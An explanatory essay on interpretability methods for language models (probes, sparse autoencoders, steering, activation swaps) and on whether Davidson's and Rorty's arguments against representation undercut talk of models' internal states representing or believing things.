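# Rorty's Rejection of Representation and the Interpretation of AI Systems' Internal States

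## What it means to say that a model represents something

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies how a trained neural network produces its outputs by examining the numbers inside it. Most of this work now concerns large language models, the networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. These models learn from huge amounts of text to predict the next word. Researchers usually describe a model's internal states as representations. For example, they say that a pattern of activity represents the Golden Gate Bridge or the position of the pieces in a board game. Some also speak of what a model believes.

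A representation, as the term is used here, is a state that stands for something else and can be correct or incorrect about it, as a map can be wrong about a road. Representationalism is the view that thought and language succeed because they represent reality accurately. On this view, a driver who believes that the bridge is closed and takes the ferry gets home because the belief matches the state of the bridge. The American philosopher Richard Rorty (1931–2007) rejected this view. Building on the work of Donald Davidson (1917–2003), he held that neither beliefs nor sentences represent anything, and that "representation" does not help explain why thought succeeds. If Rorty was right about people, interpretability researchers may be reporting their findings in a vocabulary that explains nothing. Judging whether they are requires knowing what they find and how much they claim for it.

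### Activations and probes

A language model cuts a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and converts each token into a list of numbers. The lists then pass through a series of layers, each of which revises them based on the surrounding tokens. The list for one token at one layer is called an activation, and in real models it contains thousands of numbers. Because a list of *n* numbers specifies a point in a space of *n* dimensions, researchers treat activations as vectors and study which ones lie close together and along which directions they differ.

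A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read a chosen property off these vectors. Suppose the property is being a city in France. The researchers run the model on many sentences that name cities, record the activation *h* at each city's name, and label each record yes or no. The simplest kind of probe, a linear one, consists of a list of weights *w*, one for each dimension, and a single number *b*. It computes

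score = sigmoid(w·h + b), where sigmoid(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

The product w·h multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds the results. The sigmoid then converts the total to a number between 0 and 1. Training adjusts *w* and *b* until the scores match the labels as closely as possible. The researchers then test the probe on cities outside the training set.

In an invented model with only two dimensions, training might produce *w* = (2, −1) and *b* = −0.5, and the activation at "Paris" might be (1.5, 0.5). Then *w*·*h* + *b* = 3 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 2, and the score is about 0.88. For "Osaka", with an activation of (0.2, 1.1), the sum is 0.4 − 1.1 − 0.5 = −1.2, and the score is about 0.23. The score depends only on the activation's position along *w*. Shifting the Paris activation by (1, 2), which is at right angles to *w*, moves it to (2.5, 2.5) and leaves the score at 0.88. A successful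 linear probe therefore shows that one direction in the space separates French cities from the rest.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, points out that a probe may be accurate because it picks up some other property that accompanies the target, or because it is flexible enough to extract patterns from noise. One check is to train the same kind of probe on random labels and subtract its accuracy from the accuracy on the real ones. If a probe scores 95% on French cities and 90% on random labels, most of its accuracy comes from the probe's own capacity. Low accuracy doesn't show that the property is absent, since the activation may carry it in a form that a linear probe cannot read.

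### Features, sparse autoencoders and steering

Researchers using a probe must choose in advance which property to test for. To find out which distinctions a model draws on its own, they look for features, which are directions in activation space, or occasionally single units, that they treat as standing for one thing. Single units are rarely suitable because many of them respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition. A high-dimensional space can contain far more nearly perpendicular directions than it has dimensions, so a network can represent extra features with some interference between them. This remains a hypothesis, and Barez and colleagues note that units with mixed responses can arise without superposition. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, describe the best-known example of a feature, a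 direction in Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet that becomes strongly active for the Golden Gate Bridge, both for descriptions in several languages and for photographs.

Researchers found this feature with a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained on the activations of the first. It learns a large dictionary of directions, *D*, and approximates each activation as h ≈ Dz, where *z* is a list of coefficients, nearly all zero. Training penalizes both poor reconstruction and non-zero coefficients. Researchers then collect the inputs that give a direction its largest coefficients and choose a label that fits them. The outcome depends partly on their choices. A larger dictionary may split one feature into several, and Barez and colleagues report that retraining from a different random start often reproduces fewer than half of the features. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic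 Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, reply that such results look like failures only if one assumes that a network has a single true decomposition. They would judge a decomposition by how well it supports prediction and control. That standard is reasonable, but adopting it means giving up the idea that a dictionary of features simply lists what is in the network.

Steering means changing an activation along a chosen direction and observing what the model does next. The researcher replaces *h* with h + αv, where *v* is the direction and α sets the strength. Beckmann and Queloz recount that when Anthropic amplified the Golden Gate Bridge feature, the model named the bridge in reply to a question about the most calorific food at McDonald's. The evidence from steering is this kind of change in output. In the invented model, adding 0.8 × *w* to the Osaka activation gives (1.8, 0.3) and raises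 the probe's score from 0.23 to 0.94, but that increase is arithmetic and would happen even if the rest of the network made no use of *w*.

### Vehicle and content

In this literature, "feature" sometimes means a direction inside the model and sometimes the thing that the direction purportedly stands for. Williams and colleagues recommend the philosophers' terms "vehicle" and "content" instead. The vehicle is the physical or computational state that carries a content, and the content is what the state is about or means. In the example above, the vehicle is the activation's position along *w*, and the proposed content is that the city is in France. Researchers can establish where a vehicle lies, what causes it and what it causes without taking a view of its content. Two researchers could agree on every measurement and still disagree over whether the state means France, French things in general,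 or the word "France".

The content of a representation can also be either an object, such as France, or a proposition, such as that Paris is in France, which is true or false. A direction that becomes active for France whenever Paris comes up represents at most the country, and the sentence "Paris is not in France" might well activate it too. Whether and how models build propositions from such parts is one of the open questions that Williams and colleagues list.

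### Four claims about one sentence

Take a model that has just processed the sentence "Paris is in France". A researcher might make any of four claims about one of its internal states, in rising order of strength:

1. That Paris is in France can be decoded from the state.
2. The model uses the state in producing its output.
3. The state is about Paris and France, the places, and can be correct or incorrect about them.
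4. The model believes that Paris is in France.

A probe that classifies unfamiliar cities correctly and clearly beats the random-label check establishes that the information is decodable, but not that the model uses it. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) stresses that many probes can reach the same accuracy while picking out different directions. Researchers cannot tell from accuracy alone which of these directions the model relies on, if any.

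*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a 2026 study from Anthropic, describes an experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 that used a "lens" to read the model's activations. The lens lists the words that an activation tends to make the model produce, averaged over many contexts. While the model processed a Spanish passage, "Spanish" appeared in the readout under each of four kinds of task. The researchers then replaced the vector for "Spanish" with the one for "French". The model answered "French" when asked to name the language of the passage and gave Victor Hugo when asked for a famous author in that language, but it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. The state was equally readable in every task, yet the continuation must have drawn on information held elsewhere.

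Showing that a model uses information therefore requires intervening on its activations. One method erases a property by subtracting from each activation its component along the probe's direction. In the invented model, this moves "Paris" to (0.5, 1) and "Osaka" to (0.48, 0.96), and the probe then gives both the same score, 0.38. If the model can no longer complete "Paris is in the country of" but keeps its other abilities, it was using the erased information. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) reports that the researchers who introduced this test found that a probe's accuracy need not track how much the property matters to the task. If the erasure has no effect, the result is harder to interpret, because the model may be using a redundant copy of the information.

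Swapping one content for another gives more specific evidence. In the Anthropic study, swapping the vector for "France" with the one for "China" changed the model's answers about capital, language and continent to those for China, and the same swap worked for all three questions. In 192 such trials with countries, months, animals and number words, the predicted answer ranked first in 76, and in 101 with the swap at double strength. Swaps worked most reliably for countries and poorly for number words. For some concepts, the results support a limited claim that the model uses the vector to produce its answers.

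None of this yet shows that the state is about the city of Paris. A state that leads the model to write "France" after "Paris" might register where a place is, or it might register which words tend to appear together in text. Suppose the same state occurs when the model processes a sentence about Paris, Texas. The state is wrong if it is about the location of the town under discussion, but right if it is about the country name that most often accompanies the word "Paris". Probes and swaps would give the same results on both readings. Millière and Buckner (2026) argue in *The Philosophy of Language Models* that a state can carry information and guide behaviour without being a representation, because a genuine representation must also be capable of error. Whether a state is in error depends on what it is supposed to register, and most theories hold that this is fixed by the history that shaped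 the state. Millière and Buckner observe that training to predict the next token appears to favour states that track text. Philosophers dispute whether later stages of training, which reward factual accuracy, add a function that concerns the world.

Belief requires more, because it is an attitude that a thinker takes to a content. In Williams and colleagues' example, one can believe that the house is on fire or intend that it should be, and the proposition is the same in both. A model might likewise carry the content that Paris is in France without believing it, while writing dialogue for a character who thinks so or working through a supposition. Evidence of belief would have to show that the model uses the content across many tasks, consistently with related contents (that Paris is in Europe, that someone in Paris is in France), and that it still does so when the question is reworded. Millière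 and Buckner cite the instability of models' answers across prompts as one reason for doubt. They also describe philosophers who would ascribe beliefs to a model based on its coherent behaviour alone. On that view, the fourth claim does not depend on the other three, and a model could believe that Paris is in France even if no probe ever found the state responsible.

### From decoding to belief in recent papers

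Published work often moves quickly from decoding information in a model's activations to attributing a belief to the model. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied two models that write out their reasoning before they answer. They trained probes to predict the final answer from the activations partway through the reasoning. On easier multiple-choice questions, the probes succeeded long before the written reasoning revealed the answer, and the researchers concluded that the model was already confident and that "this belief can be probed from the activations of the model". Their evidence goes beyond decoding, because they also cut the reasoning short, demanded an answer, and obtained high accuracy early on. But the probes decoded the option that the model was going to choose, and a state that predicts option C need not be about the subject of the question.

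In *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto*, Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026) trained models on synthetic documents to make them treat invented companies as real. They measured the side effects partly with "belief probes", linear probes they trained to separate true from false statements on unrelated subjects. Both the probe scores and the models' own answers showed a blurred boundary between real and made-up entities, but in the answers made-up entities had gained credibility, whereas in the probe scores real entities had lost it. So if the probes and the answers both measure belief, at least one of them measures it badly.

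Other researchers keep the vocabulary but acknowledge what their evidence leaves open. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (2026) reports "decoded beliefs", then acknowledges that probes cannot show whether these beliefs play any causal part in the model's predictions, and uses interventions to test this. By the ordering above, the word "beliefs" presupposes that the model uses what was decoded, so the paper applies the word before presenting the experiment that could establish that use.

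The first two claims, that a state is decodable and that the model uses it, require only correlation and causation respectively. The third also requires the state to stand for something, and the fourth requires a believer as well. Which of these claims does Rorty's argument apply to?

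## Davidson's argument against dividing scheme from content

Rorty's argument applies first to the third claim, that a state is about the world and can be correct or incorrect about it. The argument starts from *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, a lecture that Davidson gave in December 1973 and published the following year. Davidson (1973) attacked scheme-content dualism, the view that knowledge has two ingredients, a conceptual scheme and the content it works on. The scheme is a system of concepts or a whole language. The content is either the world before anyone has described it or raw sensory experience. Researchers use "content" in a different sense when they say that a state has the content that Paris is in France.

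The dualism appeals to people who think that different cultures, or different periods of science, view one world through different concepts. The linguist Benjamin Lee Whorf held that Hopi and English organize experience too differently to be calibrated against each other. The historian Thomas Kuhn wrote that scientists in different traditions live in different worlds. Davidson pointed out that Whorf explained the Hopi outlook in English and that Kuhn described superseded science in modern terms, so neither had found a difference that prevents translation. A radically different scheme would have to be expressed in a language that we could not translate at all. Davidson therefore treated a scheme as a set of languages that can be translated into one another, and asked whether the idea of a wholly untranslatable language makes sense. The same question arises for an AI model whose internal states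 might classify things in ways that no human could put into words.

### Organizing and fitting

If a language could be untranslatable, something other than translatability would have to make it a language. Writers usually suggest that this is its relation to the world or to experience. Some say a scheme organizes the world or experience, and others say it fits them.

We can organize something only if it contains several things. A request to organize a closet but not the shirts and shoes in it makes no sense. Likewise, a language can organize the world only if it applies to separate objects, and we can say that it does so only if we can pick out those objects too. Experience must also have parts, and if these are events such as stubbing a toe or hearing an oboe, a language that organizes them is already much like ours. Davidson allowed that such a language might contain a predicate with no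 equivalent in English. We could notice the gap because we and its speakers would be talking about the same objects, and because most of the rest of their language would translate into ours.

Fitting is a relation between whole sentences and the evidence. A false theory may fit all the evidence collected so far, so the relevant evidence has to be everything that anyone could ever observe. Davidson argued that saying a theory fits all of this evidence is just saying that it is true. When someone says "My skin is warm", the sentence is true if and only if the speaker's skin is warm. This condition involves skin and warmth, but no fact or experience for the sentence to fit. An alien scheme would then be one whose sentences are largely true but untranslatable.

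A realist may fairly object to equating fit with truth, since two incompatible theories could agree with every possible observation, and at most one of them would be true. But this objection doesn't provide a better test, because nobody can check whether a sentence agrees with the evidence without some idea of what it means.

### Truth and translation

Davidson's next premise is that we have no understanding of truth, as it applies to a language, apart from translation. He took his support from the Polish logician Alfred Tarski, who had asked what a theory of truth for a particular language must achieve. Tarski's answer, Convention T, requires the theory to entail, for every sentence *S* of the language, a theorem of the form

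*S* is true if and only if *p*,

where *p* is *S* itself or a translation of *S* into the language of the theory.

A theory of truth, stated in English, for a small fragment of German needs three axioms: "Schnee" refers to snow; a thing satisfies "ist weiss" if and only if it is white; and a sentence that joins a name to a predicate is true if and only if the thing the name refers to satisfies the predicate. Together they entail that "Schnee ist weiss" is true if and only if snow is white. A finite theory can cover infinitely many sentences if it adds axioms for words such as "und" and "nicht".

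Davidson held that Convention T embodies our best intuition about how we use the concept of truth. Since Convention T relies on translation into a language we know, he saw little hope for a test that separates truth from translation. Without such a test, we could not make sense of a conceptual scheme that is "largely true but untranslatable".

This step is the most open to doubt, partly because Davidson's own theory of meaning reverses Tarski's order of explanation. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson*, Tarski took translation for granted to define truth, whereas Davidson took truth for granted to explain meaning. Davidson therefore could not require that *p* translate *S*, and asked only that the theorems be true. This weaker requirement allows absurd theorems, such as that "Schnee ist weiss" is true if and only if grass is green, which is true because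 snow is white and grass is green. Davidson replied that the error would spread through the rest of the theory and become apparent when German speakers pointed at snow and said "Das ist Schnee".

The reply is plausible, but it assumes an interpreter who already grasps truth and uses it to arrive at a translation. A defender can say that the interpreter still cannot apply the concept of truth to particular German sentences before pairing them with English ones. But this limit on applying the concept doesn't imply that an untranslatable sentence could not be true.

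### Interpreting a stranger

Davidson also considered languages that we could translate only in part. To address this case, he described radical interpretation, in which an interpreter starts out knowing neither what a speaker means nor what the speaker believes, and works out both together from the speaker's behaviour and circumstances. This is difficult because we need to understand people's words to learn what they believe in any detail, but we can't work out what their words mean without already knowing a good deal about their beliefs.

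Suppose that a visitor to a harbour town hears a resident say "Vesh tolu".

1. The visitor judges from the resident's manner that he holds the sentence true. This does not require knowing what it means.
2. Over several days, the resident accepts the sentence when the ferry is in dock and rejects it when the ferry is out.
3. The visitor assumes that the resident is right about so plain a matter, and infers a theorem of Tarski's form: "Vesh tolu", as the resident uses it at a given time, is true if and only if the ferry is in dock at that time.
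4. The visitor compares other sentences. The resident says "Vesh karu" when the ferry has left and "Mipa tolu" when the fishing boat is in dock. So "vesh" seems to refer to the ferry, and "tolu" to apply to whatever is in dock.
5. One foggy morning the resident says "Vesh tolu" when only a coal barge is in dock. Either he has mistaken the barge for the ferry or "vesh" covers barges too. If he rejects the sentence on clear mornings when only the barge is there, the visitor should blame the fog.

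Davidson's own example favors the opposite interpretation. A companion with good eyesight and a clear view sees a ketch sail past and calls it a yawl, a similar boat with one mast placed differently. It is more likely that he uses the word "yawl" differently than that he has misjudged the position of the mast.

The assumption in the third step is an instance of the principle of charity, which requires an interpreter to take a speaker to be mostly right and mostly consistent. Amoretti, De Caro and Ervas, in *One Hundred Years of Donald Davidson*, point out that these two requirements can conflict. Suppose the resident sincerely says that the ferry never docks on feast days. Then, on a feast day, he rejects "Vesh tolu" with the ferry in front of him. The visitor can interpret him as consistent by attributing to him the false belief that the boat is a different one.

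Davidson held that charity is not optional, because nothing can count as a mistake until an interpreter has matched a good many sentences. According to Glanzberg (2018), in *The Concept of Truth*, Davidson concluded from this that no facts fix meaning or belief beyond those that radical interpretation could reveal. If so, being mostly right is part of having beliefs at all. Davidson later put more emphasis on "triangulation", in which speaker and interpreter respond to a common cause.

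It also follows that when a speaker rejects a sentence we firmly accept, no general principle requires us to conclude that his concepts, rather than his beliefs, differ from ours. *Davidson on Truth, Meaning, and Conceptual Schemes*, a set of teaching notes from Georgetown University, interprets the argument as showing that there is only one set of concepts, ours. Davidson expressly declined to say this because, he argued, if we cannot make sense of the claim that schemes differ, we cannot make sense of the claim that they are all one either.

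### From rejecting schemes to rejecting representation

In "The Myth of the Subjective", a later essay, Davidson wrote that "beliefs are true or false, but they represent nothing". Representation is a relation between two things, and he thought that giving up scheme and content leaves neither of them. He rejected inner objects, such as sense data, that a thinker would contemplate in order to learn about the world. *The Relevance of Radical Interpretation* quotes him as calling beliefs "constructs" of our theories of interpretation and action. He also rejected facts as things for sentences to represent, such as the fact that Paris is in France. He had argued in the 1960s that if true sentences correspond to facts, they all correspond to the same one.

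This argument, which Jon Barwise and John Perry later named the slingshot, has two main premises. The equivalence premise holds that logically equivalent sentences correspond to the same fact. The substitution premise holds that a sentence still corresponds to the same fact if we replace one description in it with another that picks out the same thing. Now take four sentences:

1. Paris is in France.
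2. The *x* such that (*x* is Socrates and Paris is in France) = the *x* such that *x* is Socrates.
3. The *x* such that (*x* is Socrates and snow is white) = the *x* such that *x* is Socrates.
4. Snow is white.

Sentences 1 and 2 are logically equivalent. The long description in sentence 2 picks out Socrates if Paris is in France and nothing otherwise, so the identity holds exactly when Paris is in France. By the equivalence premise, sentences 1 and 2 therefore correspond to the same fact. Since snow is also white, the long descriptions in sentences 2 and 3 both pick out Socrates, so by the substitution premise these sentences also correspond to the same fact. Sentences 3 and 4 do too, by the equivalence premise. The argument works for any two true sentences, so there is at most one "Great Fact". By the same reasoning, a model state that represented the fact that Paris is in France would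 also represent the fact that snow is white.

Critics reply that no single reading of the descriptions makes both premises plausible. MacFarlane makes this objection in a review of *Facing Facts*, Stephen Neale's 2001 book on the slingshot. On Bertrand Russell's analysis, a description does not name anything. "The author of *Facing Facts* wrote *Descriptions*" means that exactly one person wrote *Facing Facts* and that this person also wrote *Descriptions*. "The author of *Descriptions* wrote *Descriptions*" doesn't mention *Facing Facts* at all. Although Neale wrote both books, there is little reason to think that these sentences report the same fact, so the substitution premise is doubtful. If a description instead stands for a person, as a name does, substitution is harmless. But then sentence 2 is partly about Socrates and sentence 1 is not, which casts doubt on the equivalence premise.

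The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Slingshot Argument* lists John Searle among those who reject the equivalence premise and Jonathan Bennett among those who reject substitution, and says that Barwise and Perry reject both. The drawback of rejecting equivalence is that facts become so fine-grained that sentences true in exactly the same possible circumstances may correspond to different facts. Still, many theories of descriptions avoid the collapse, and MacFarlane reasonably puts the burden on Davidson to defend one that doesn't.

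The weakness of the slingshot also affects the argument against schemes. Davidson supported the lecture's claim that no thing makes a sentence true by citing his 1969 paper on facts, which relies on the slingshot. If there are many facts after all, a true but untranslatable sentence could be one that corresponds to a fact that none of our sentences reports.

Davidson had another reason for giving up correspondence. In 1969 he still thought that Tarski's axioms, which link words to things, amounted to a kind of correspondence theory, but Glanzberg recounts that he later called this a mistake. The visitor to the harbour can test theorems about whole sentences against what the resident accepts and rejects, but can test the axiom that "vesh" refers to the ferry only through the theorems it helps to generate. Davidson concluded that reference is a device of the interpreter's theory and that there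 is no further fact about what words refer to. Hartry Field, by contrast, had argued in 1972 that Tarski's theory needs an independent account of what reference consists in.

Davidson's conclusion again depends on the premise that a radical interpreter could find out all the facts about meaning. Interpretability researchers have evidence that such an interpreter lacks, because they can examine and alter the workings of the system that produces the sentences. They may treat this as evidence of what the system's states mean, but a follower of Davidson would treat it only as evidence of how the system produces its behaviour.

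Davidson allowed a harmless use of the word "represent". He wrote that true beliefs represent the world correctly if this means only that they are true because of the way the world is. He also held that things outside a person help to determine what the person thinks. He compared mental states to sunburn, which is a condition of the skin but counts as sunburn only because the sun caused it. Sunburned skin does not represent the sun. Similarly, the correct description of a model's state could depend on the cities or texts that caused it, even if the state does not represent them.

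### Nagel's objection

Thomas Nagel objected in *The View from Nowhere* (1986) that Davidson's argument makes reality depend on what we are able to think. Nagel observed that people with a permanent mental age of nine cannot come to understand Maxwell's equations or Gödel's theorem. If everyone were like that, the equations would still hold, and a philosopher in that community who dismissed the idea of truths its members could not understand would be wrong. Our own understanding may be limited in the same way compared with that of some possible beings.

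Drawing on his lecture, Davidson could reply that adults can describe what a nine-year-old fails to understand because the two agree about so much else, such as food, weather and small numbers. The example is therefore a partial failure of translation against a background of success. Davidson accepted such cases and denied only that we can make sense of one without that background. He also insisted that giving up the dualism leaves objective truth intact, since whether a sentence is true still depends on the objects it is about.

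This deals with the example but not with the possibility behind it. Nagel needs only the general idea of a truth that no human could grasp. That idea makes sense unless truth is unintelligible apart from translation into our language, which is the premise most open to doubt. *Davidson on Truth, Meaning, and Conceptual Schemes* suggests that Davidson confuses whether we have reason to believe that a community speaks a language with whether it does. Davidson saw this danger and refused simply to stipulate that whatever we cannot interpret is not speech. He said that this had to be shown by argument, but his argument mostly concerns what an interpreter could have grounds to say.

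### Features that no one can label

Interpretability provides a test, because researchers sometimes find features that nobody was looking for. Kelly notes in *Beyond Pattern Matching* that sparse autoencoders recovered abstract features of discourse structure from Claude 3 Sonnet, for concepts that no human had explicitly labelled during training. Researchers can label such features afterwards, so the lack of a label in training does not make them untranslatable. The hard case would be a direction that changes the model's output when researchers steer with it, even though nobody can say what the inputs that activate it have in common.

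A direction might become active at the last ingredient of a recipe, the bracket that closes a line of code and the final line of a limerick. English has no single word for this, but "the completion of something begun earlier" comes close. If the direction also became active on enough other inputs, no such phrase would work. Researchers could still list the passages and record the effects of steering. They would be like someone who meets a predicate with no English equivalent but can pick out the objects it applies to. Davidson's argument allows for such a feature, so it does not guarantee that every feature has a human label.

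It is harder to establish whether the feature is a concept. A concept can be applied correctly or incorrectly, and to say that the feature had misfired on a passage, researchers would need some idea of what it should respond to. If they had that idea, they would already have begun to translate. They might ask a second AI model to explain the feature, but Davidson anticipated this kind of move. He imagined that we could translate Saturnian and that Saturnian speakers could translate Plutonian, but that we could not translate Plutonian ourselves. He then asked how we would know that the Saturnians were translating. If the second model accurately predicted when the feature would be active, that would show that there was a pattern, but not that the pattern was a concept.

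M. Beatrice Fazi has made the more sweeping argument that because a language model does not sense the external world, it builds a self-contained one from the relations among words. Denson (2025) uses Davidson against this view in *On the Very Idea of a (Synthetic) Conceptual Scheme*. He argues that we can recognize a model's false statements as errors only because we take most of its output to be ordinary language about things we also talk about. He also denies that the model's vectors are a hidden language, or that converting words into vectors and back is translation. Where there is no language to translate, nobody can say that translation has failed. He compares the vectors to the electrochemical activity of a brain, which is essential to speech but is not a use of language.

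Denson's comparison removes one reason for calling a model's activations an alien scheme. It also means that Davidson's argument, which concerns languages and their speakers, does not apply to individual features. Nor is Davidson's work enough to support Denson's further claim that models' sentences mostly refer to our world. Radical interpretation starts from sentences that a speaker holds true, and Denson doubts that a model holds anything true. He relies instead on his view that the beliefs of the people who wrote the training data shape the output in the aggregate.

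Davidson's argument therefore gives good reason to think that we could never identify a wholly untranslatable set of concepts as concepts. It rules out such a set only if an interpreter could discover everything about meaning, a premise that Nagel and many interpretability researchers would reject.

The philosopher Huw Price has shown that one can accept Davidson's conclusion and still worry that our concepts are local to us. He makes this point in *On the Road with Rorty, Davidson, and Ramberg* (Price, 2026), which prints a lecture he first gave in 1999. We might discover that we have certain concepts only because of contingent features of our biology, so that creatures with a different constitution could not say what we say with them. A follower of Davidson may refuse to call those creatures language users, but our concepts would still depend on our constitution.

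Price calls such concepts hardware-dependent, where "hardware" means roughly whatever speakers cannot change by ordinary means. In a language model this would presumably include the trained weights as well as the chips, since a conversation does not alter them. He sets aside limits of processing power, so he does not mean a feature we fail to grasp only because it has too many conditions. His examples are concepts that depend on a particular kind of response. People learn to say "That's red" when their visual systems are in a certain state, but it does not follow that they are talking about their visual systems. Price argues that such dependence cannot always be part of what speakers say.

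A model might likewise sort text by a response that human brains lack. Researchers could use a full account of the circuit that produces the response to predict when the feature becomes active, but the account would not enable them to apply the concept themselves, if the feature is a concept. Price treats how far human concepts depend on hardware as an empirical question, and Davidson's argument does not settle it in advance for people or models.

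## Rorty's argument that representation explains nothing

Davidson held that beliefs represent nothing because there is nothing of the right kind for them to represent. Rorty agreed, and separately argued that even if beliefs did stand in some special relation to reality, citing that relation would not help explain why some beliefs serve us better than others.

### Justification without a mirror

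Rorty prepared the way for this argument in *Philosophy and the Mirror of Nature* (1979). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Richard Rorty*, his main target was the idea that knowledge is a mental mirroring of the world outside the mind. We can tell whether a mirror distorts only by comparing part of the image with something we already trust. Philosophers had suggested trusting either sensations, which the world forces on us, or truths that follow from the meanings of words. Rorty drew on Wilfrid Sellars to argue against relying on sensations, and on W. V. Quine to argue against relying on meanings.

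Sellars argued that a bare sensation cannot justify anything, and he called the contrary view "the myth of the given". In his example, a shop assistant looks at a blue tie under electric light and reports that it is green. The sensation causes the report, but whether anyone should trust the report depends on what people know about how ties look in that light.

Quine denied that there is a sharp line between sentences true by meaning alone and sentences true because of how things are. He held that people can give up any sentence if they change enough of their other beliefs. For example, atoms were once indivisible by definition, and physicists dropped the definition after discovering the electron.

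Rorty concluded that justification is a social practice. People justify claims to one another by standards that their community accepts, and no sensation or definition stands outside the practice to certify it. He added that we cannot get outside our beliefs and our language to find a test other than coherence. Davidson at first quoted this remark with approval as an objection to the correspondence theory of truth, but in 1990 he decided that the objection was unsound (Sandbothe 2003, *Davidson and Rorty on Truth*). Realists had claimed only that our beliefs may or may not correspond to the world, whether or not we can tell, and never that we can compare our beliefs with the world directly. Rorty's later argument is harder to answer in this way because it concerns what correspondence would explain.

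### The argument from the missing test

The argument appears in compressed form in Rorty's introduction to *Objectivity, Relativism, and Truth* (1991). Written out, it has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Representationalists say that accurate representation explains success. On their account, atomic physics works because the word "atom", and the theories that contain it, represent atoms accurately.
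2. This explanation is informative only if we can find out whether a representation is accurate in some way other than by seeing whether it succeeds.
3. There is no other way.
4. Therefore the explanation is empty.

Rorty did not state premise 2, but the conclusion does not follow without it. He compared the representationalist to the doctor in Molière's play who says opium puts people to sleep because of its "dormitive power", which only renames the effect. A chemist who traces the effect to morphine does better, because she can detect morphine in a sample without giving it to anyone. Rorty objects that nobody can detect accuracy the way the chemist detects morphine.

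He also pointed out that things can be useful without representing anything. A thumb helps us grip a hammer and a fulcrum helps a lever raise a rock, but the thumb does not correspond to the hammer or the fulcrum to the rock. Representationalists, he said, give us no way to decide whether a word is useful because it corresponds to something or useful in the way a thumb is. But the comparison does not show that words are like thumbs. A road map is also a tool, and it seems to help travellers because its layout matches that of the roads.

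Rorty's case against representation came partly from Darwin. In a section he wrote for the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pragmatism* (1998), he argued that we can explain how a species gradually developed language much as we explain how it developed spears or pots, but that it is harder to explain how a species came to represent the universe as it is in itself, apart from the species' needs. He allowed that an earthworm or a thermostat contains representations in a weak sense, because internal arrangements make it react to certain stimuli, but he thought it made little sense to ask whether these representations are accurate.

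That seems wrong about thermostats. If a thermostat mounted above a radiator reads 24 degrees in an 18-degree room, the householder will call the reading an error. Rorty could answer that the householder sets the standard for error by wanting to know the room's temperature. The earthworm has no such standard unless natural selection provides one, as Ruth Millikan and David Papineau hold.

Everyday beliefs are a more serious difficulty for premise 3. The driver in the earlier example believes that the bridge is closed, takes the ferry and gets home. Anyone can check his belief by telephoning the bridge authority, without waiting to see whether he arrives. Rorty could accept this and still say that representation adds nothing to the explanation. The bridge was closed, the driver believed that it was, and so he took the ferry. Calling his belief accurate only repeats that the bridge was closed,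 as he believed.

But this reply works less well for groups of beliefs. Suppose a hundred drivers set out, each relying on a different belief about a road, a ford or a timetable. Most of those with true beliefs get home, and most of the others do not. A hundred separate explanations would miss this pattern, and we need a word such as "true" or "accurate" to state it. A deflationist, who holds that calling a belief true adds nothing to the belief, would say that the word merely abbreviates the hundred explanations. That may be right, but then accuracy has a place in explaining success. Rorty can still deny that the word names a relation between mind and world.

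The argument applies to interpretability research. If researchers' only evidence that a model contains an accurate map of a city is that it gives good directions, they explain nothing by citing the map. Probes and interventions provide more evidence, because researchers can use them to read or change an internal state before the model gives directions. It remains unclear whether this tests the state's accuracy or only its presence and effects.

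### Williams and Lewis

The English philosopher Bernard Williams denied premise 3 for science. In *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985) he argued that when scientists come to agree, the best explanation may be that their answer represents how things are. He did not expect this to hold for agreement in ethics. He thought the explanation had substance because science supplies the details. The physics of light and the physiology of the eye explain, without using the concept of green, why people agree that grass is green and why a creature with different eyes would sort leaves differently. Williams hoped for an "absolute conception" of the world that would depend as little as possible on the human point of view, and would explain how humans came to have that point of view and to form the conception itself.

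Rorty replied in "Is Natural Science a Natural Kind?", in the 1991 volume, that "they agreed because of how things are" is another case of dormitive power. A historian can explain the agreement by what the scientists wanted, how they trained and what their instruments showed. The science we use to show that the eyes and the instruments are reliable is part of what Williams wanted to vindicate. Huetter (2023) describes this as Rorty's theoretical objection to realism in general, which is that we cannot test our criteria for an accurate description without circularity.

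A circular check can still fail, so passing it is some evidence. Optics might have implied that the moons Galileo saw near Jupiter were reflections inside his telescope. Rorty could describe passing such checks as more success, but this weakens premise 3. Around 1900, some chemists used atomic formulas very successfully while doubting that atoms existed. Jean Perrin then showed that more than a dozen methods, using phenomena as different as the jittering of grains in water and the blue of the sky, gave nearly the same figure for the number of molecules in a standard quantity of a substance. Most of the doubters then accepted that atoms existed. Perrin's results were a separate test if "success" means the usefulness of the formulas. Rorty could count those results as success too, but then nothing could ever be a separate test, and premise 3 would be true by stipulation.

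Rorty's best answer is that Perrin settled whether there are atoms, which is a question for physicists, and not whether the word "atom" corresponds to them. This is the same answer he can give about the driver. It suggests that his argument depends less on the lack of a test than on the claim that accuracy adds nothing once we have said how things are.

David Lewis gives a reason to doubt premise 2. He was responding to Hilary Putnam, who had argued that we can make any consistent theory true by assigning suitable objects to its words, if the world contains enough objects. If no assignment is better than any other, a theory that passes all our tests cannot be false. Lewis answered that some assignments are better than others because of how the world is. A few properties, such as mass and charge, are natural, meaning that they mark real similarities between things, while most are arbitrary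 groupings. On his view, our words refer to the most natural properties that fit our use of them. What physicists have said so far about electrons would also fit a word that applied to electrons until 2100 and to positrons afterwards. Lewis would say that "electron" does not mean this, because being an electron is the more natural property.

A theory could then pass every test and still be inaccurate. Lewis offered no way to detect this. He thought we should accept natural properties because they also help explain what a law of nature is, what makes two things similar and which patterns we can safely extrapolate. People argue for many theoretical ideas this way, so premise 2 is too strict if it requires a separate test of each representation.

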